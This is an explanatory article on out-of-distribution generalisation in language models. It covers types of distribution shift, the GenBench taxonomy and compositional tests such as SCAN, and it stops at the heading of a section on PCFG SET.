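# Kinds of out-of-distribution generalisation in language models and how they are tested

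## What does "out of distribution" mean for a language model?

A language model is a program that estimates which words are likely to come next in a text. Its developers fit it to a large body of text, the training data, by adjusting the numbers inside it (its parameters) to improve its predictions. Generalisation is the ability to do well on inputs that were not in the training data.

A probability distribution is like a source that produces some examples often and others rarely. New text from the same source as the training data is in-distribution. Text from a source with different probabilities is out-of-distribution (OOD). It may cover different topics, have longer sentences, or combine familiar words in ways that don't appear in the training data. A model can do very well on in-distribution text and still fail on OOD text.

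### How developers train a model and how people use it

Training starts with pretraining. Developers set the model's parameters to random values and run it on a huge amount of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position the model predicts the next token, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token more probable. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the result a "base model". It has a broad store of information, but developers have not yet adapted it to a particular use.

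Fine-tuning does that fitting by continuing the training on a smaller and usually narrower dataset. In supervised fine-tuning, the dataset pairs inputs with correct outputs, such as product reviews with the labels "positive" and "negative". In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs and developers reward the good ones. Many developers now add a phase called *midtraining* between pretraining and fine-tuning. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines it as training on more specialised data than pretraining uses, such as code and mathematics, while keeping some of the general text.

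A language model trained in stages has no single "training distribution", because the data changes from one stage to the next. The amounts can also be very unequal. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, reports that the largest was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens in pretraining and about 1.9 trillion in mid-training, followed by reinforcement learning in five separate domains and a final round of supervised fine-tuning. The training sequences were about 8,000 tokens long in pretraining and up to 512,000 by the end of mid-training.

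After training, people use the model by writing a request, called a prompt, and the model continues the text. A prompt may include a few solved examples, such as three reviews with their labels, followed by a fourth review without one. If the model picks up the task from these examples, researchers call this in-context learning. The word "learning" is a little misleading, since the model's parameters don't change.

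### What a random split measures

A test of generalisation needs a split, a rule that decides which examples go into training and which into the test. For decades, researchers in natural language processing (NLP) usually split a dataset at random, training on most of it and testing on the rest. In *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) point to many studies in which models with top scores on random splits failed on other kinds of test data. They also set out a taxonomy of generalisation tests, known as GenBench after the project behind it.

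A random split prevents a model from succeeding just by memorising its training examples, unless the dataset contains duplicates. But because examples are assigned at random, the training and test sets have the same mix of topics, authors, sentence lengths and errors, apart from sampling noise. Statisticians call such data independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. The test score therefore estimates how well the model would do on more data from the same source, but not on other kinds of data. To test that, the experimenter has to split the data by a chosen property, for instance by putting all the long sentences in the test set, or get the test data from a different source.

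Random splits can hide spurious correlations, which are patterns that predict the answer in the training data but are not part of the task. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives an example from outside language, in which a startup wanted a blood test for a disease that mainly affects older men. The startup had blood from patients but had trouble getting it from healthy older men, so it took samples from university students instead. A classifier could have told the two groups apart almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or diet, without detecting the disease. A random split would not have revealed the problem, because the held-out samples would also have come from old patients and young students.

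Language data contain similar cues. In some datasets, the model has to decide whether the second of two sentences contradicts the first. Hupkes and colleagues note that negation words in the second sentence appear with the answer "contradiction" often enough that a model can guess without reading the first.

The experimenter also needs a way to score the outputs. When the output is a single label, accuracy is the share of labels that are correct. When it is a sequence, such as a translation or a list of actions, many tests use exact-match accuracy, the share of outputs that match the correct output in full. A single wrong token makes the whole output count as wrong, so the measure is stricter for long outputs than for short ones. If a model gets each token right with probability 0.95, independently of the others, it will produce a ten-token output without error about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰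 ≈ 0.60) and a fifty-token output only about 8% of the time. A fall in exact-match accuracy from short to long outputs may therefore come from the accumulation of small errors rather than from a new kind of failure.

### Covariate shift, concept shift and full shift

Let x stand for an input and y for the correct output. The joint distribution p(x, y) gives the probability of meeting that input together with that output, and one can always write it as a product:

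p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x)

Here p(x) is the probability of the input x, and p(y|x) is the probability that y is the correct output for that input. So p(y|x) describes the task, and p(x) describes the inputs it is performed on. Either factor alone, both, or neither can change between training and test, which gives four cases.

| Relation of test data to training data | Inputs, p(x) | Correct output for a given input |
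|---|---|---|
| No shift (in-distribution) | same | same |
| Covariate shift | changes | same |
| Concept shift | same | changes |
| Full shift | changes | changes |

The term "covariate shift" comes from statistics, where input variables are called "covariates". A model trained on short sentences and tested on long ones faces a covariate shift, provided that sentence length does not change which answer is correct. Most OOD tests in NLP are of this type, because it is unclear what good generalisation would be under a pure concept shift, as Hupkes and colleagues point out. In that case, the same input has one correct answer in training and another in the test. *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives an extreme example in which the pictures of cats and dogs stay the same, but the correct label for every cat becomes "dog" and for every dog "cat". A classifier could not detect this change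 from the pictures, so some assumption about what stays fixed is necessary.

Opinions on full shift have changed. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) mentions full shifts only for completeness, describing them as rare and "so hard that we currently consider them impossible to solve". Hupkes and colleagues are less pessimistic, because when a model moves from English to Finnish, for example, almost every input is new, so there are few sentences for which the old answer has become wrong. They add that full shifts arise readily in language modelling, where x is the text so far and y is the next token. Moving from newspapers to chat messages changes both how texts begin and how they continue from a given beginning.

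The GenBench taxonomy uses "label shift" for what the table calls concept shift. Most statisticians and machine-learning researchers use the term differently. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018), it means that p(y), the overall frequency of each answer, changes while p(x|y) stays the same. The paper's motivating example is a disease that becomes more common while its symptoms stay the same. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) still uses the term in this sense, and Moreno-Torres and colleagues call the same thing "prior probability shift".

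The two usages overlap, because a label shift in the statisticians' sense can also be a full shift in the terms of the table. Suppose the phrase "it's okay" occurs in 30% of negative reviews and 10% of positive ones, in both the training and test data. If half of the training reviews are negative, a training review with this phrase is negative with probability 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.05) = 0.75. If only a fifth of the test reviews are negative, the probability falls to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.08) ≈ 0.43, so the best guess changes from negative to positive. The frequency of the phrase also changes, from 20% of reviews to 14%.

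### A worked example: "it doesn't run"

Hupkes and colleagues illustrate concept shift with the phrase "it doesn't run". This is a complaint in a software review but praise in a mascara review, because mascara that runs leaves streaks on the face.

Suppose every review in a dataset consists of the same three words, which are negative when said of software and positive when said of mascara. The task is to label each review positive or negative. In the training data, 90% of the reviews are about software and 10% are about mascara, and in the test data the proportions are reversed. The input is always the same, so p(x) doesn't change, but p(negative|x) falls from 0.9 in training to 0.1 in the test. This is a pure concept shift. The best the model can learn to do is answer "negative" every time, which is correct for 90% of the training reviews but only 10% of the test reviews. A larger or more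 capable model would do no better, because the input doesn't show which product is being reviewed.

Now put the product's name in front of each review: "software: it doesn't run" and "mascara: it doesn't run". The correct answer to the software input is "negative" in both datasets, and the correct answer to the mascara input is "positive" in both. What differs is only how often each input occurs. The concept shift has become a covariate shift, and a model that has learned both answers will get every test review right. (Had the two products occurred in the same proportions in training and test, there would now be no shift of any kind.)

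A standard remedy for covariate shift is importance weighting, which weights each training example in proportion to the ratio p_test(x) / p_train(x). Here, each mascara review gets a weight of 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 and each software review a weight of 1/9. Importance weighting has an important limit for OOD tests: if the training data contain no mascara reviews, the ratio has a zero in its denominator and there are no examples to weight. The shift is still a covariate shift, but the model must have learned from another source, perhaps pretraining, what it means for mascara to run.

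Whether a change is a covariate shift or a concept shift thus depends on what one includes in x. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) state this in general form in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, using Z for relevant facts that the text does not contain, such as who wrote it or who labelled it. They assume that the model's expected error given both X and Z is the same in both distributions. Without Z, the expected error given X alone can differ between them. It can also differ when the text contains the relevant fact but the model's internal numerical representation has lost it.

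The missing fact is often the date. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example "Which team does Messi play for?" A model whose training data predates 2023 may answer Paris Saint-Germain instead of Inter Miami. If the question states the year, it usually has one correct answer, though players sometimes change clubs mid-season.

The correct label for a sentence can change with the task. A rude sentence may deserve the label "negative" when the task is to judge sentiment and "positive" when it is to detect toxicity. An instruction at the start of the prompt distinguishes the two tasks, just as the product's name does for the reviews.

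### Where a shift can lie

A modern model is trained in several stages, so describing test data as "different from the training data" leaves out which stage's data is meant. Hupkes and colleagues distinguish where in the process a shift can occur, and researchers can ask a different question about each place.

- Between training and test. Researchers train a model from scratch on one distribution and test it on another. They usually know both datasets, so they can ask directly what the model made of its data.
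- Between fine-tuning and test. A pretrained model undergoes fine-tuning on, say, software reviews and then meets mascara reviews. The question is whether the fine-tuning produced a skill that reaches beyond its own examples.
- Between pretraining and fine-tuning. Here the fine-tuning data differ from the pretraining data, but the test is a random split of the fine-tuning data. Such an experiment shows how useful the pretraining was as a preparation for something new.
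- Between pretraining and test. The model gets no further training and answers prompts straight away, as in in-context learning.

Some experiments combine several of these shifts. The mascara reviews are OOD with respect to the fine-tuning data, but a pretraining corpus from the web very probably includes many reviews of cosmetics. If the fine-tuned model labels the mascara reviews correctly, it may have generalised from the software reviews or used what it learned about mascara in pretraining.

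Whether a test item is OOD depends on the model being tested. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) gives the example of TinyStories, a collection of simple stories that GPT-4 wrote. The collection should contain almost no spelling mistakes, so a story with a typo is OOD for a small model trained only on TinyStories. The typo would not make the story OOD for a model trained on the web, where typos are common.

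For large models, it is hard to draw the line between in-distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) data. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) observes that OOD is a less clear-cut notion for language than in other areas of machine learning, partly because nobody has a satisfactory model of the distribution of natural language. The pretraining data are also often secret, so researchers can only assume a shift, and the test items may even be in the training data.

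*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a model can score well and look robust because the benchmark resembles its pretraining data, but still fail when the user's goals or the form of the interaction change. For example, a test built from dialogues might use only familiar sentences but put the model in a situation that its training never included.

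## Which kinds of generalisation do researchers distinguish?

The GenBench taxonomy, by Hupkes and colleagues, has five axes. Two of them, already introduced, are the type of shift (covariate, concept or full) and its locus (the stages of training and testing between which it occurs). The other three are the motivation for the test, the type of generalisation, and the source of the shift, meaning how researchers obtained training and test data that differ.

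Researchers have four motivations for studying generalisation. Those with a practical motivation want to know where they can use a model or how to improve it. Those with a cognitive motivation compare models with people, or use models to form hypotheses about human language. Those with an intrinsic motivation want to know whether a model has learned the task its developers intended or a shortcut that gives the same answers. Those motivated by fairness and inclusivity study whether a model works for different groups of people and for languages with little data.

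On the shift-type axis, Hupkes and colleagues also use the label "assumed shift" for studies that assume, without checking, that the training and test data differ.

### The six types

- Compositional generalisation means giving the correct output for new combinations of known parts and known rules. Suppose a model has learned to translate from sentences that contain "brown dog" and "black cat" but never "brown cat". A test item could be "The brown cat is asleep."
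- Structural generalisation means handling grammatical forms or sentence structures not seen in training. In the "wug" tests of psycholinguistics, the experimenter shows a person an invented noun and asks for its plural. The same item works for a model, which should continue "one wug, two" with "wugs".
- Generalisation across tasks is the ability of a single model to take on tasks other than those it was trained for. After fine-tuning on translation and summarisation, the model might have to say whether a review is positive or negative.
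- Generalisation across languages is the transfer of a skill from one language to another. A model fine-tuned to label English reviews might get "Ce film est une merveille".
- Generalisation across domains means doing the same task on texts with a different topic or style. A translation model trained on edited news might get "omg this update is trash lol". There is no precise definition of a domain, and Hupkes and colleagues also place texts from a different period under this heading.
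- Robustness means keeping performance when accidental regularities of the training data no longer hold. In the sentence-pair task where negation often goes with the answer "contradiction", a test item could pair "The shop is closed" with "The shop is not open". The second sentence follows from the first, so a model that relies on the word "not" gets it wrong.

Compositional and structural generalisation are easy to confuse. A compositional test requires the model to output a representation of the input's meaning, such as a translation or a logical formula. A structural test only requires the model to process or produce correct forms, so this kind of test is easier to run on a plain language model, which has no separate space of meanings.

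### Divisions within the types

Researchers have subdivided compositional generalisation in the most detail. *Compositionality decomposed* (Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues, 2019) collects what linguists and philosophers had meant by compositionality and divides it into five facets, each with its own test.

| Facet | What the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Systematicity | recombines known parts and rules in combinations not seen in training | understands "brown cat" after "brown dog" and "black cat" |
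| Productivity | handles inputs longer or more deeply nested than any seen in training | interprets 40-word sentences after training on sentences of up to 20 words |
| Substitutivity | gives the same output when a synonym replaces a word | translates "sofa" and "couch" the same way |
| Localism | works out the smaller parts first and builds the whole from the results | treats 14 − (2 + 3) like 14 − 5 |
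| Overgeneralisation | applies a rule to a case that is an exception | produces "goed" instead of "went" |

Only systematicity and productivity are defined as abilities to handle new inputs. The test for overgeneralisation uses no OOD data, since the experimenters put exceptions to a rule in the training set and track how the model treats them during training. A model that at first applies the rule to these exceptions, even though its training data contradicts this, has presumably learned the rule.

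A single dataset can contain compositional tests of very different difficulty, which an average score hides. In COGS, a test by Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen, the model turns English sentences into logical formulas. *Compositional Generalization via Structural Identification in a Category-Theoretic Framework* (2026) regroups the 21 kinds of test item in COGS into six classes and lists them with the accuracies that Kim and Linzen reported for a Transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. Accuracy ranged from 38% to 99% on the six kinds in which a verb appears in a new pattern, such as the passive after training on the active, but from 0 to 17% on the five kinds in which a word the model had seen only on its own appears in a sentence.

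The other types have looser subdivisions. Structural generalisation covers syntax (the arrangement of words) and morphology (the forms of words). Under robustness, Hupkes and colleagues discuss cues that annotators accidentally leave in the data, standard train-test splits that stay fixed for years, and groups of people who are over- or under-represented in the training data.

The subdivisions overlap. For example, a test sentence may have more levels of nested clauses than any training sentence. Asking the model for the sentence's meaning tests productivity, which is part of compositional generalisation, while asking it only to choose the right verb ending tests structural generalisation. Substitutivity is also close to robustness, because both concern outputs that should stay the same when something irrelevant in the input changes.

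### Four sources of shift

To describe where a shift comes from, Hupkes and colleagues start from a base distribution p(x, y, τ) that covers all the data in an experiment. The symbol τ stands for a property of each example, such as the number of words in it. A partitioning rule f then picks out the examples for each dataset:

p_train(x, y) = p(x, y | f_train(τ) = true)

p_test(x, y) = p(x, y | f_test(τ) = true)

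For a length test, f_train might be true for sentences of up to 20 words and f_test for longer ones. The property can also be something not visible in the text, such as the date of writing or how quickly the model learned the example. Experimenters may control the base data, the rule, both or neither.

| Source | Example | Control over the texts | Control over the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturally occurring | train on newspapers, test on chat messages | none | none |
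| Partitioned natural data | put the long sentences of one corpus in the test set | none | full |
| Generated shift | train on natural text, test on sentences written to defeat a suspected shortcut | over one side | through the generated side |
| Fully generated | produce all inputs and outputs with a small grammar | full | full |

A failure is easier to explain when researchers control how the test data differ from the training data. Newspapers and chat messages differ in vocabulary, spelling, sentence length and topic all at once, so a lower score on the chat messages could be due to any of these. Splitting one corpus by sentence length removes some of these differences, though long natural sentences may also contain rarer words and more complicated grammar. With a fully generated language, researchers can keep each word's frequency the same in training and test and change only how the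 words are combined.

However, a generated language may have little in common with the text on which people use the model. Hupkes and colleagues find that more than 20% of practically motivated studies use partitioned or fully generated data, and they question how much a developer can learn from such studies about real applications. They also know of very few studies that compare results across sources.

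### What researchers have tested

Hupkes and colleagues used the taxonomy to classify 619 experiments from 449 papers. They searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of computational linguistics, for papers with "generalise", "generalisation" or the American spellings in the title or abstract, then removed those that used only random splits or used the word to refer to the generalisation of a method. One annotator labelled each paper, a second checked the labels, and a third settled the remaining disagreements. These counts and the shares below come from the preprint. The abstract of the journal version, *A taxonomy and review of generalization research in NLP* (2023), gives "over 700 experiments", so the shares may have changed slightly.

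Generalisation across domains was the most common type, accounting for more than 30% of the studies. Robustness, cross-task and compositional generalisation followed, and structural and cross-lingual generalisation were the least common. Almost half of the studies used naturally occurring shifts, and 11% used fully generated data. Fairness motivated 3% of the studies. The vast majority considered covariate shift, but the share of assumed shifts had risen over the preceding years, probably because researchers increasingly tested models whose training data were too large to analyse or not public.

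These figures depend on the survey's search terms. Researchers who study several languages often write "transfer" where others write "generalisation", so the search may have missed some of their work. It may have missed fairness studies for a similar reason. The survey is best read as an overview of the work that researchers call generalisation.

The types also differ in the data used to test them. Researchers test compositional generalisation mainly with fully generated data, which they hardly ever use for robustness, cross-task or cross-lingual generalisation. They test those three types mostly with naturally occurring shifts. Structural generalisation is the only type they test with all four sources. These differences make comparisons between types hard to interpret. If a model does worse on compositional tests than on cross-domain tests, it may be because recombination is difficult for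 it or because the compositional tests use an artificial language.

Some studies' methods also do not match their motivations. Compositional generalisation has long featured in theories of the human mind, but researchers most often test it for practical reasons. Hupkes and colleagues point out that there is little evidence that more compositional models do better on natural language tasks. Cognitively motivated studies mostly train a model on one dataset and test it on another, but an adult in a psychology experiment already has a lifetime of experience with language, and so is more like a pretrained model than one trained from scratch.

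### Filling in an evaluation card

To make such choices visible, Hupkes and colleagues propose that researchers add an evaluation card to each paper, marking each experiment's value on the five axes. Suppose a shop fine-tunes a pretrained model to label software reviews as positive or negative, then tests it on mascara reviews from the same website to learn whether the shop can use the model for its cosmetics department.

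| Axis | Value for this experiment |
|---|---|
| Motivation | practical |
| Generalisation type | across domains |
| Shift type | covariate |
| Shift source | naturally occurring |
| Shift locus | between fine-tuning and test |

Most of the card is easy to fill in, but the shift type takes some judgement. If reviews such as "it doesn't run" don't name the product, there is some concept shift as well. Hupkes and colleagues would still mark the shift as covariate, because they count a change of domain as covariate when the task stays the same. The card also leaves out the difference between the pretraining text and the software reviews. According to GenBench's guide for annotators, there is probably always a covariate shift between pretraining and fine-tuning. Annotators leave it out unless the difference is deliberate, because a label that fits every study wouldn't help tell them apart.

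GenBench's evaluation cards share their name with an EvalEval Coalition project, presented in *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026). The project records the context of published benchmark scores, such as the prompts and who ran the evaluation. *Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) offers a questionnaire with its own five dimensions. Both document AI evaluations in general, whereas a GenBench card describes only how a test of generalisation works.

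### Diversity shift and correlation shift

Machine-learning researchers outside NLP use a division with only two categories. In *OoD-Bench*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2021) separate the features that determine the correct label from those that don't. In a photograph of an aeroplane, the shape determines the label and the colour of the sky does not. They assume that the labelling rule is the same in training and test, and that the features that determine the label occur in both. The difficulty then comes from the other features, written z. Let p be the training distribution and q the test distribution. S is the set of values of z that occur in only one of p and q, and T is the set that occur in both.

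Diversity shift: D_div = ½ ∫_S |p(z) − q(z)| dz

Correlation shift: D_cor = ½ ∫_T √(p(z) q(z)) Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz

Both measures run from 0 to 1. The first is large when the test data have new features, and the second is large when familiar features go with different labels than in the training data. The square root gives little weight to features rare in either dataset.

Two invented examples show the difference (sums replace the integrals because z has only a few values). In the first, all the training reviews are about books, all the test reviews are about films, and half of each are positive. The subject of a review doesn't determine whether it is positive, and neither subject occurs in both datasets, so the diversity shift is ½ (1 + 1) = 1 and the correlation shift is 0. In the second, half of the reviews in each dataset contain an exclamation mark. In the training data, 90% of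 the reviews with the mark and 10% of those without it are positive, and in the test data these percentages are swapped. Reviews with and without the mark occur in both datasets, so the diversity shift is 0. The reviews with the mark and those without it each contribute √(0.5 × 0.5) × (0.8 + 0.8) = 0.8, so the correlation shift is ½ (0.8 + 0.8) = 0.8.

For real data, Ye and colleagues train a neural network to tell which dataset an example comes from and estimate both quantities from the network's features. Most of the image datasets they examined had mainly one kind of shift. They then compared 15 algorithms designed for OOD generalisation with ordinary training, which minimises the average error on the training data. None of the 15 was consistently better on both groups of datasets. On Colored MNIST, where the colour of a handwritten digit predicts its label in training but is misleading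 in the test, the Invariant Risk Minimization algorithm reached 60.2% accuracy, against 29.9% for ordinary training. On CelebA, a set of face photographs with a more realistic correlation shift, it was slightly worse than ordinary training, at 85.4% against 87.2%.

These experiments used no text, so they can't show that the same pattern holds for language models. But they give a reason to distinguish robustness from generalisation across domains, because a method that helps with one kind of shift may not help with the other. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026), a study of a class of interpretable statistical models, still uses this division and describes diversity shift as a generalisation of covariate shift.

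In GenBench's terms, however, both kinds are covariate shifts when x is the whole input, because the labelling rule never changes. In the exclamation-mark example, p(y|z) changes only because z leaves out the words that make a review positive or negative. The two divisions therefore do not correspond to each other. Robustness tests mostly involve correlation shift, and tests across domains or languages mostly involve diversity shift. Compositional tests fit neither category well, because the meaning of "brown cat" depends on the combination. If the combination counts as a feature, a feature that determines the answer is missing from the training data, and Ye and colleagues assume that this does not happen.

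### Where the GenBench categories overlap

Two of the six types, compositional and structural generalisation, are abilities that researchers look for in a model. Three others, generalisation across tasks, across languages and across domains, are defined by how the test data differ from the training data, whatever ability the model uses. One experiment can easily involve both kinds, for instance if a translation model trained on news has to translate new combinations of words in chat messages.

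Of these kinds of generalisation, robustness overlaps most with the others. The preprint defines it as learning a solution that doesn't depend on spurious correlations. The GenBench website defines it as how well models generalise to "different input distributions representing the same task", which also describes the mascara experiment and most tests across languages. The preprint's narrower definition is more useful because it picks out tests in which a specific regularity in the training data no longer holds.

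GenBench treats fairness as a motivation for a study, not a type of generalisation, so a study of unequal performance must also be assigned a type. Hupkes and colleagues give training on Standard American English and testing on African-American English as an example of different domains, but under robustness they also discuss models that fail for groups under-represented in the training data. Two careful annotators could therefore reasonably choose different types for the same study. Since GenBench registers only one motivation per experiment, a study with both a practical and a fairness motivation may also be missing from the 3% counted under fairness.

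The taxonomy also has no measure of the size of a shift, as Hupkes and colleagues acknowledge. A test on slightly longer sentences gets the same card as one on sentences ten times as long. The GenBench organisers ran a challenge on this problem in 2024. Participants had to measure the distance between a public training corpus and a well-known test set, then build a version of the test set that was further from the corpus. The GenBench (2024) workshop accepted two full papers for the challenge.

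The list of loci is also too short for models with midtraining or several rounds of fine-tuning, since it covers pretraining, at most one further round of training, and a test. Hupkes and colleagues expected longer pipelines and say that the taxonomy can be extended to any number of stages. The GenBench project's news page has no entry after July 2024 and does not mention a revised version.

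## Can a model recombine known words and rules in new ways?

Someone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn named this ability systematicity in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) and based an argument about the human mind on it. The papers that introduced SCAN, PCFG SET and CFQ, three datasets for testing whether neural networks have this ability, all cite their work.

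### What Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn compared two kinds of theory about the mind. In Classical theories, thinking consists of operations on symbols, which combine into larger structures much as words combine into sentences. In Connectionist theories, the mind is a network of simple units that pass signals through weighted connections, and learning changes the weights. Today's language models are very large networks of this general kind.

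Fodor and Pylyshyn imagine someone who learns a language by memorising an enormous phrase book, to show what a mind without systematicity would be like. This person could know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, because each entry is independent of the others. Nobody knows their native language this way. But a speaker can know the word "cat" without knowing "deciduous conifer", so systematicity concerns how words combine, and a fair test has to teach the model every word first.

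Their explanation is that sentences have parts. If "John" and "the girl" are both noun phrases, a rule that allows "John loves the girl" also allows "the girl loves John". Each word must also contribute roughly the same meaning to both sentences, which they call the principle of compositionality. Idioms are exceptions, because knowing what "kicked" and "bucket" mean does little to explain "the man kicked the bucket". They extend the argument to thoughts. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, so they conclude that the two thoughts must consist of the same parts and that the mind must contain structured symbols.

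Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that a neural network can be systematic, because it can implement a Classical system. They object that a network without structured symbols gives no reason to expect systematicity. Suppose a network has one feature for John as the person who loves and another for John as the person who is loved. These features are no more related to each other than to "has a handle", so the network could easily represent the thought that John loves Mary but not the thought that Mary loves John. If no human mind is like that, the fact needs an explanation. They conclude that the mind is not a Connectionist network at the level of thoughts, although it may be one at the level of neurons. *Systematicity redux* (McLaughlin, 2009) restates this as a dilemma: a Connectionist theory that can't explain systematicity is inadequate, and one that explains it by implementing structured mental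 symbols is not an alternative to the Classical theory.

The argument rests on an empirical premise. Fodor and Pylyshyn admit it is uncertain exactly how systematic natural languages are, but they are willing to bet even animals' minds are systematic. An animal that could learn to pick the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle, but could not learn to pick the one in which the triangle is larger, would be evidence against this view.

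Test scores are only indirect evidence in the argument. If a network fails to recombine words it knows, its architecture and training did not guarantee systematicity. But a network that succeeds may have learned something that works like Classical rules, which Fodor and Pylyshyn could count as an implementation of their own theory.

### SCAN and the word "jump"

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2018) introduced SCAN, a dataset of 20,910 commands in very simple English, each paired with a sequence of actions. A grammar generates the commands from 13 words, and the sequences use 6 different actions.

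| Command | Actions |
|---|---|
| jump | JUMP |
| jump left | LTURN JUMP |
| jump thrice | JUMP JUMP JUMP |
| jump around right | RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP |
| jump opposite left after walk twice | WALK WALK LTURN LTURN JUMP |

The verbs "walk", "run" and "look" behave exactly like "jump", so a learner that has worked out what each word does can carry out any command, including ones it has never seen.

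Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, which read the command one word at a time and then write the actions one at a time. They tried 180 configurations, trained each from scratch five times, and measured exact-match accuracy. On a random split with 80% of the commands in training, the best configuration scored 99.8%. Accuracy was still about 93% with 4% of the commands in training, but fell to about 54% with 2% and 5% with 1%.

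A random split requires less recombination than it may seem to. In the 2% condition, every test command without "and" or "after" also appeared in the training set, eight times on average, so the network mostly had to join two familiar commands.

Another split is much closer to Fodor and Pylyshyn's example. The training set contains "jump" only as a command on its own, together with all the commands that use the other verbs. The test set contains all the longer commands with "jump", such as "jump twice". To make sure the network learned the word, Lake and Baroni made "jump" about a tenth of the examples shown in training. This is a covariate shift, because the rules stay the same and only the inputs are new. The best configuration on this split scored 1.2%, and the one that had done best across all the experiments scored 0.08%.

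When they treated "turn left" in the same way, the best score was 90.3%. This is probably because JUMP appeared only as the output for "jump", while the action LTURN also appears in the output for "walk left" and many other training commands, so the network got practice at producing LTURN inside longer sequences.

The network's errors on "turn left" were also strange. In a typical run it made 45 errors, all on commands that joined "turn left" or "turn left thrice" to another command. It could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left", though a person who understood the longer command would be very unlikely to fail on the shorter one.

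The network's internal representations help explain the failure on "jump". Lake and Baroni compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. The nearest neighbours of "run" were "look" (0.73) and "walk" (0.65), whereas the nearest neighbour of "jump" was "run", at only 0.15. The network had not grouped "jump" with the other verbs, so it did not apply what it had learned about them to "jump".

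Lake and Baroni worried that nothing in the training data showed that "jump" is a verb like "walk", so they added some longer "jump" commands to the training set. Accuracy on the remaining "jump" commands rose to 38.3% with 8 added commands, 77.8% with 16 and 88.4% with 32. A learner that had found the rule should need very few examples, so they take the slow improvement as a sign that the network was accumulating evidence case by case.

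They also tested this on English-to-French translation. They added 1,000 copies of "I am daxy", with the translation "je suis daxiste", to the training data of a small translation network, then tested it on eight new sentences such as "you are daxy" and "he is not daxy". It translated only one correctly, but got all eight right when the word was "tired", which had occurred in 80 different constructions in training.

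### New combinations of familiar words

The "jump" split tests both whether a model can learn how a new word behaves and whether it can combine that word with others. In *Rearranging the Familiar*, Loula, Baroni and Lake (2018) say the failure arguably has more to do with learning the new word. They therefore used only words with plenty of training examples and removed particular combinations from training. All four of their splits leave out some commands with "right" and keep the matching commands with "left". They used the recurrent network that had done best overall in the earlier study.

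| Commands left out of training | Examples that stay in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| "jump around right" | "walk around right", "jump around left" | 98.43% |
| any verb with "opposite right" | "jump opposite left", "walk right" | 47.62% |
| any verb directly followed by "right" | "jump left", "walk around right" | 23.49% |
| any verb with "around right" | "jump around left", "walk right" | 2.46% |

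The network could apply "around right" to "jump" after training on the phrase with the other three verbs, and training with just one other verb was almost enough. But when the phrase was missing from training altogether, the network could not derive its meaning from "around left" and "right". This demonstrates the lack of systematicity better than the "jump" split does, because the training data included every word in many contexts.

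Length can't be the whole explanation. A network that had learned "run opposite right" often failed on "run right", which is shorter in both words and actions. Length may still play some part, since "opposite right" requires two turns and one action, while "around right" requires four of each, and Loula and colleagues suggest that the extra repetition made the task harder. The score for "opposite right" also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of almost 18 percentage points.

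The network learned the missing phrase gradually, much as it had learned "jump". With 64 training commands that contained "around right" after a single verb, it reached about 70% on "jump around right", and it needed about 512 to reach its best score. Some of its errors were again hard to explain if it had learned a rule. It correctly carried out "jump right after walk around right", but on "walk around right" alone it made one of the four turns to the left.

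### Does a high score on SCAN require composition?

Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018), in *Jump to better conclusions*, question what success on SCAN shows. They argue that a model can do well by moving a pointer through the command and translating each phrase in turn, without keeping track of what it has already written. In real tasks such as translation, however, the choice of each word depends on the words already written.

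To test this, they cut the connections through which a network receives its own previous outputs. They also reversed the dataset to create NACS, in which the model receives the actions and has to write a command. For the actions WALK JUMP, both "walk and jump" and "jump after walk" count as correct. But a model that has begun with "walk" must continue with "and", so the correct next word depends on what the model has already written.

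The table gives their results for one type of recurrent network with attention, a mechanism that lets the network use individual input words while it produces its output.

| Test | Intact network | Without its previous outputs |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, random split | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| NACS, random split | 99.8% | 51.2% |
| SCAN, "turn left" | 59.1% | 90.8% |
| NACS, "turn left" | 55.9% | 16.9% |
| SCAN, "jump" | 12.5% | 0.7% |
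| NACS, "jump" | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The damaged network scored more than 30 points higher on SCAN's "turn left" split but 39 points lower on the reversed task. So a high score on SCAN can come from a simple strategy that would fail elsewhere, and a model's rank on SCAN is a poor predictor of its rank on a task with more realistic outputs.

The objection applies to successes but doesn't explain the failures, since a model that can't do "jump twice" has not learned even the simple strategy. But the failures also need careful interpretation, because Bastings and colleagues got much higher scores on some tests when they trained their networks somewhat differently, stopping when accuracy on a separate validation set was highest. The intact network reached 12.5% on "jump", compared with the earlier best of 1.2%, and 58.2% after they added a single longer "jump" command to its training set. In the translation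 experiment, one of their networks translated 70.8% of the "daxy" sentences correctly from English to French, compared with 12.5% before. The original scores are therefore results for particular networks trained in a particular way, not limits of the architecture.

### PCFG SET and pairs of functions

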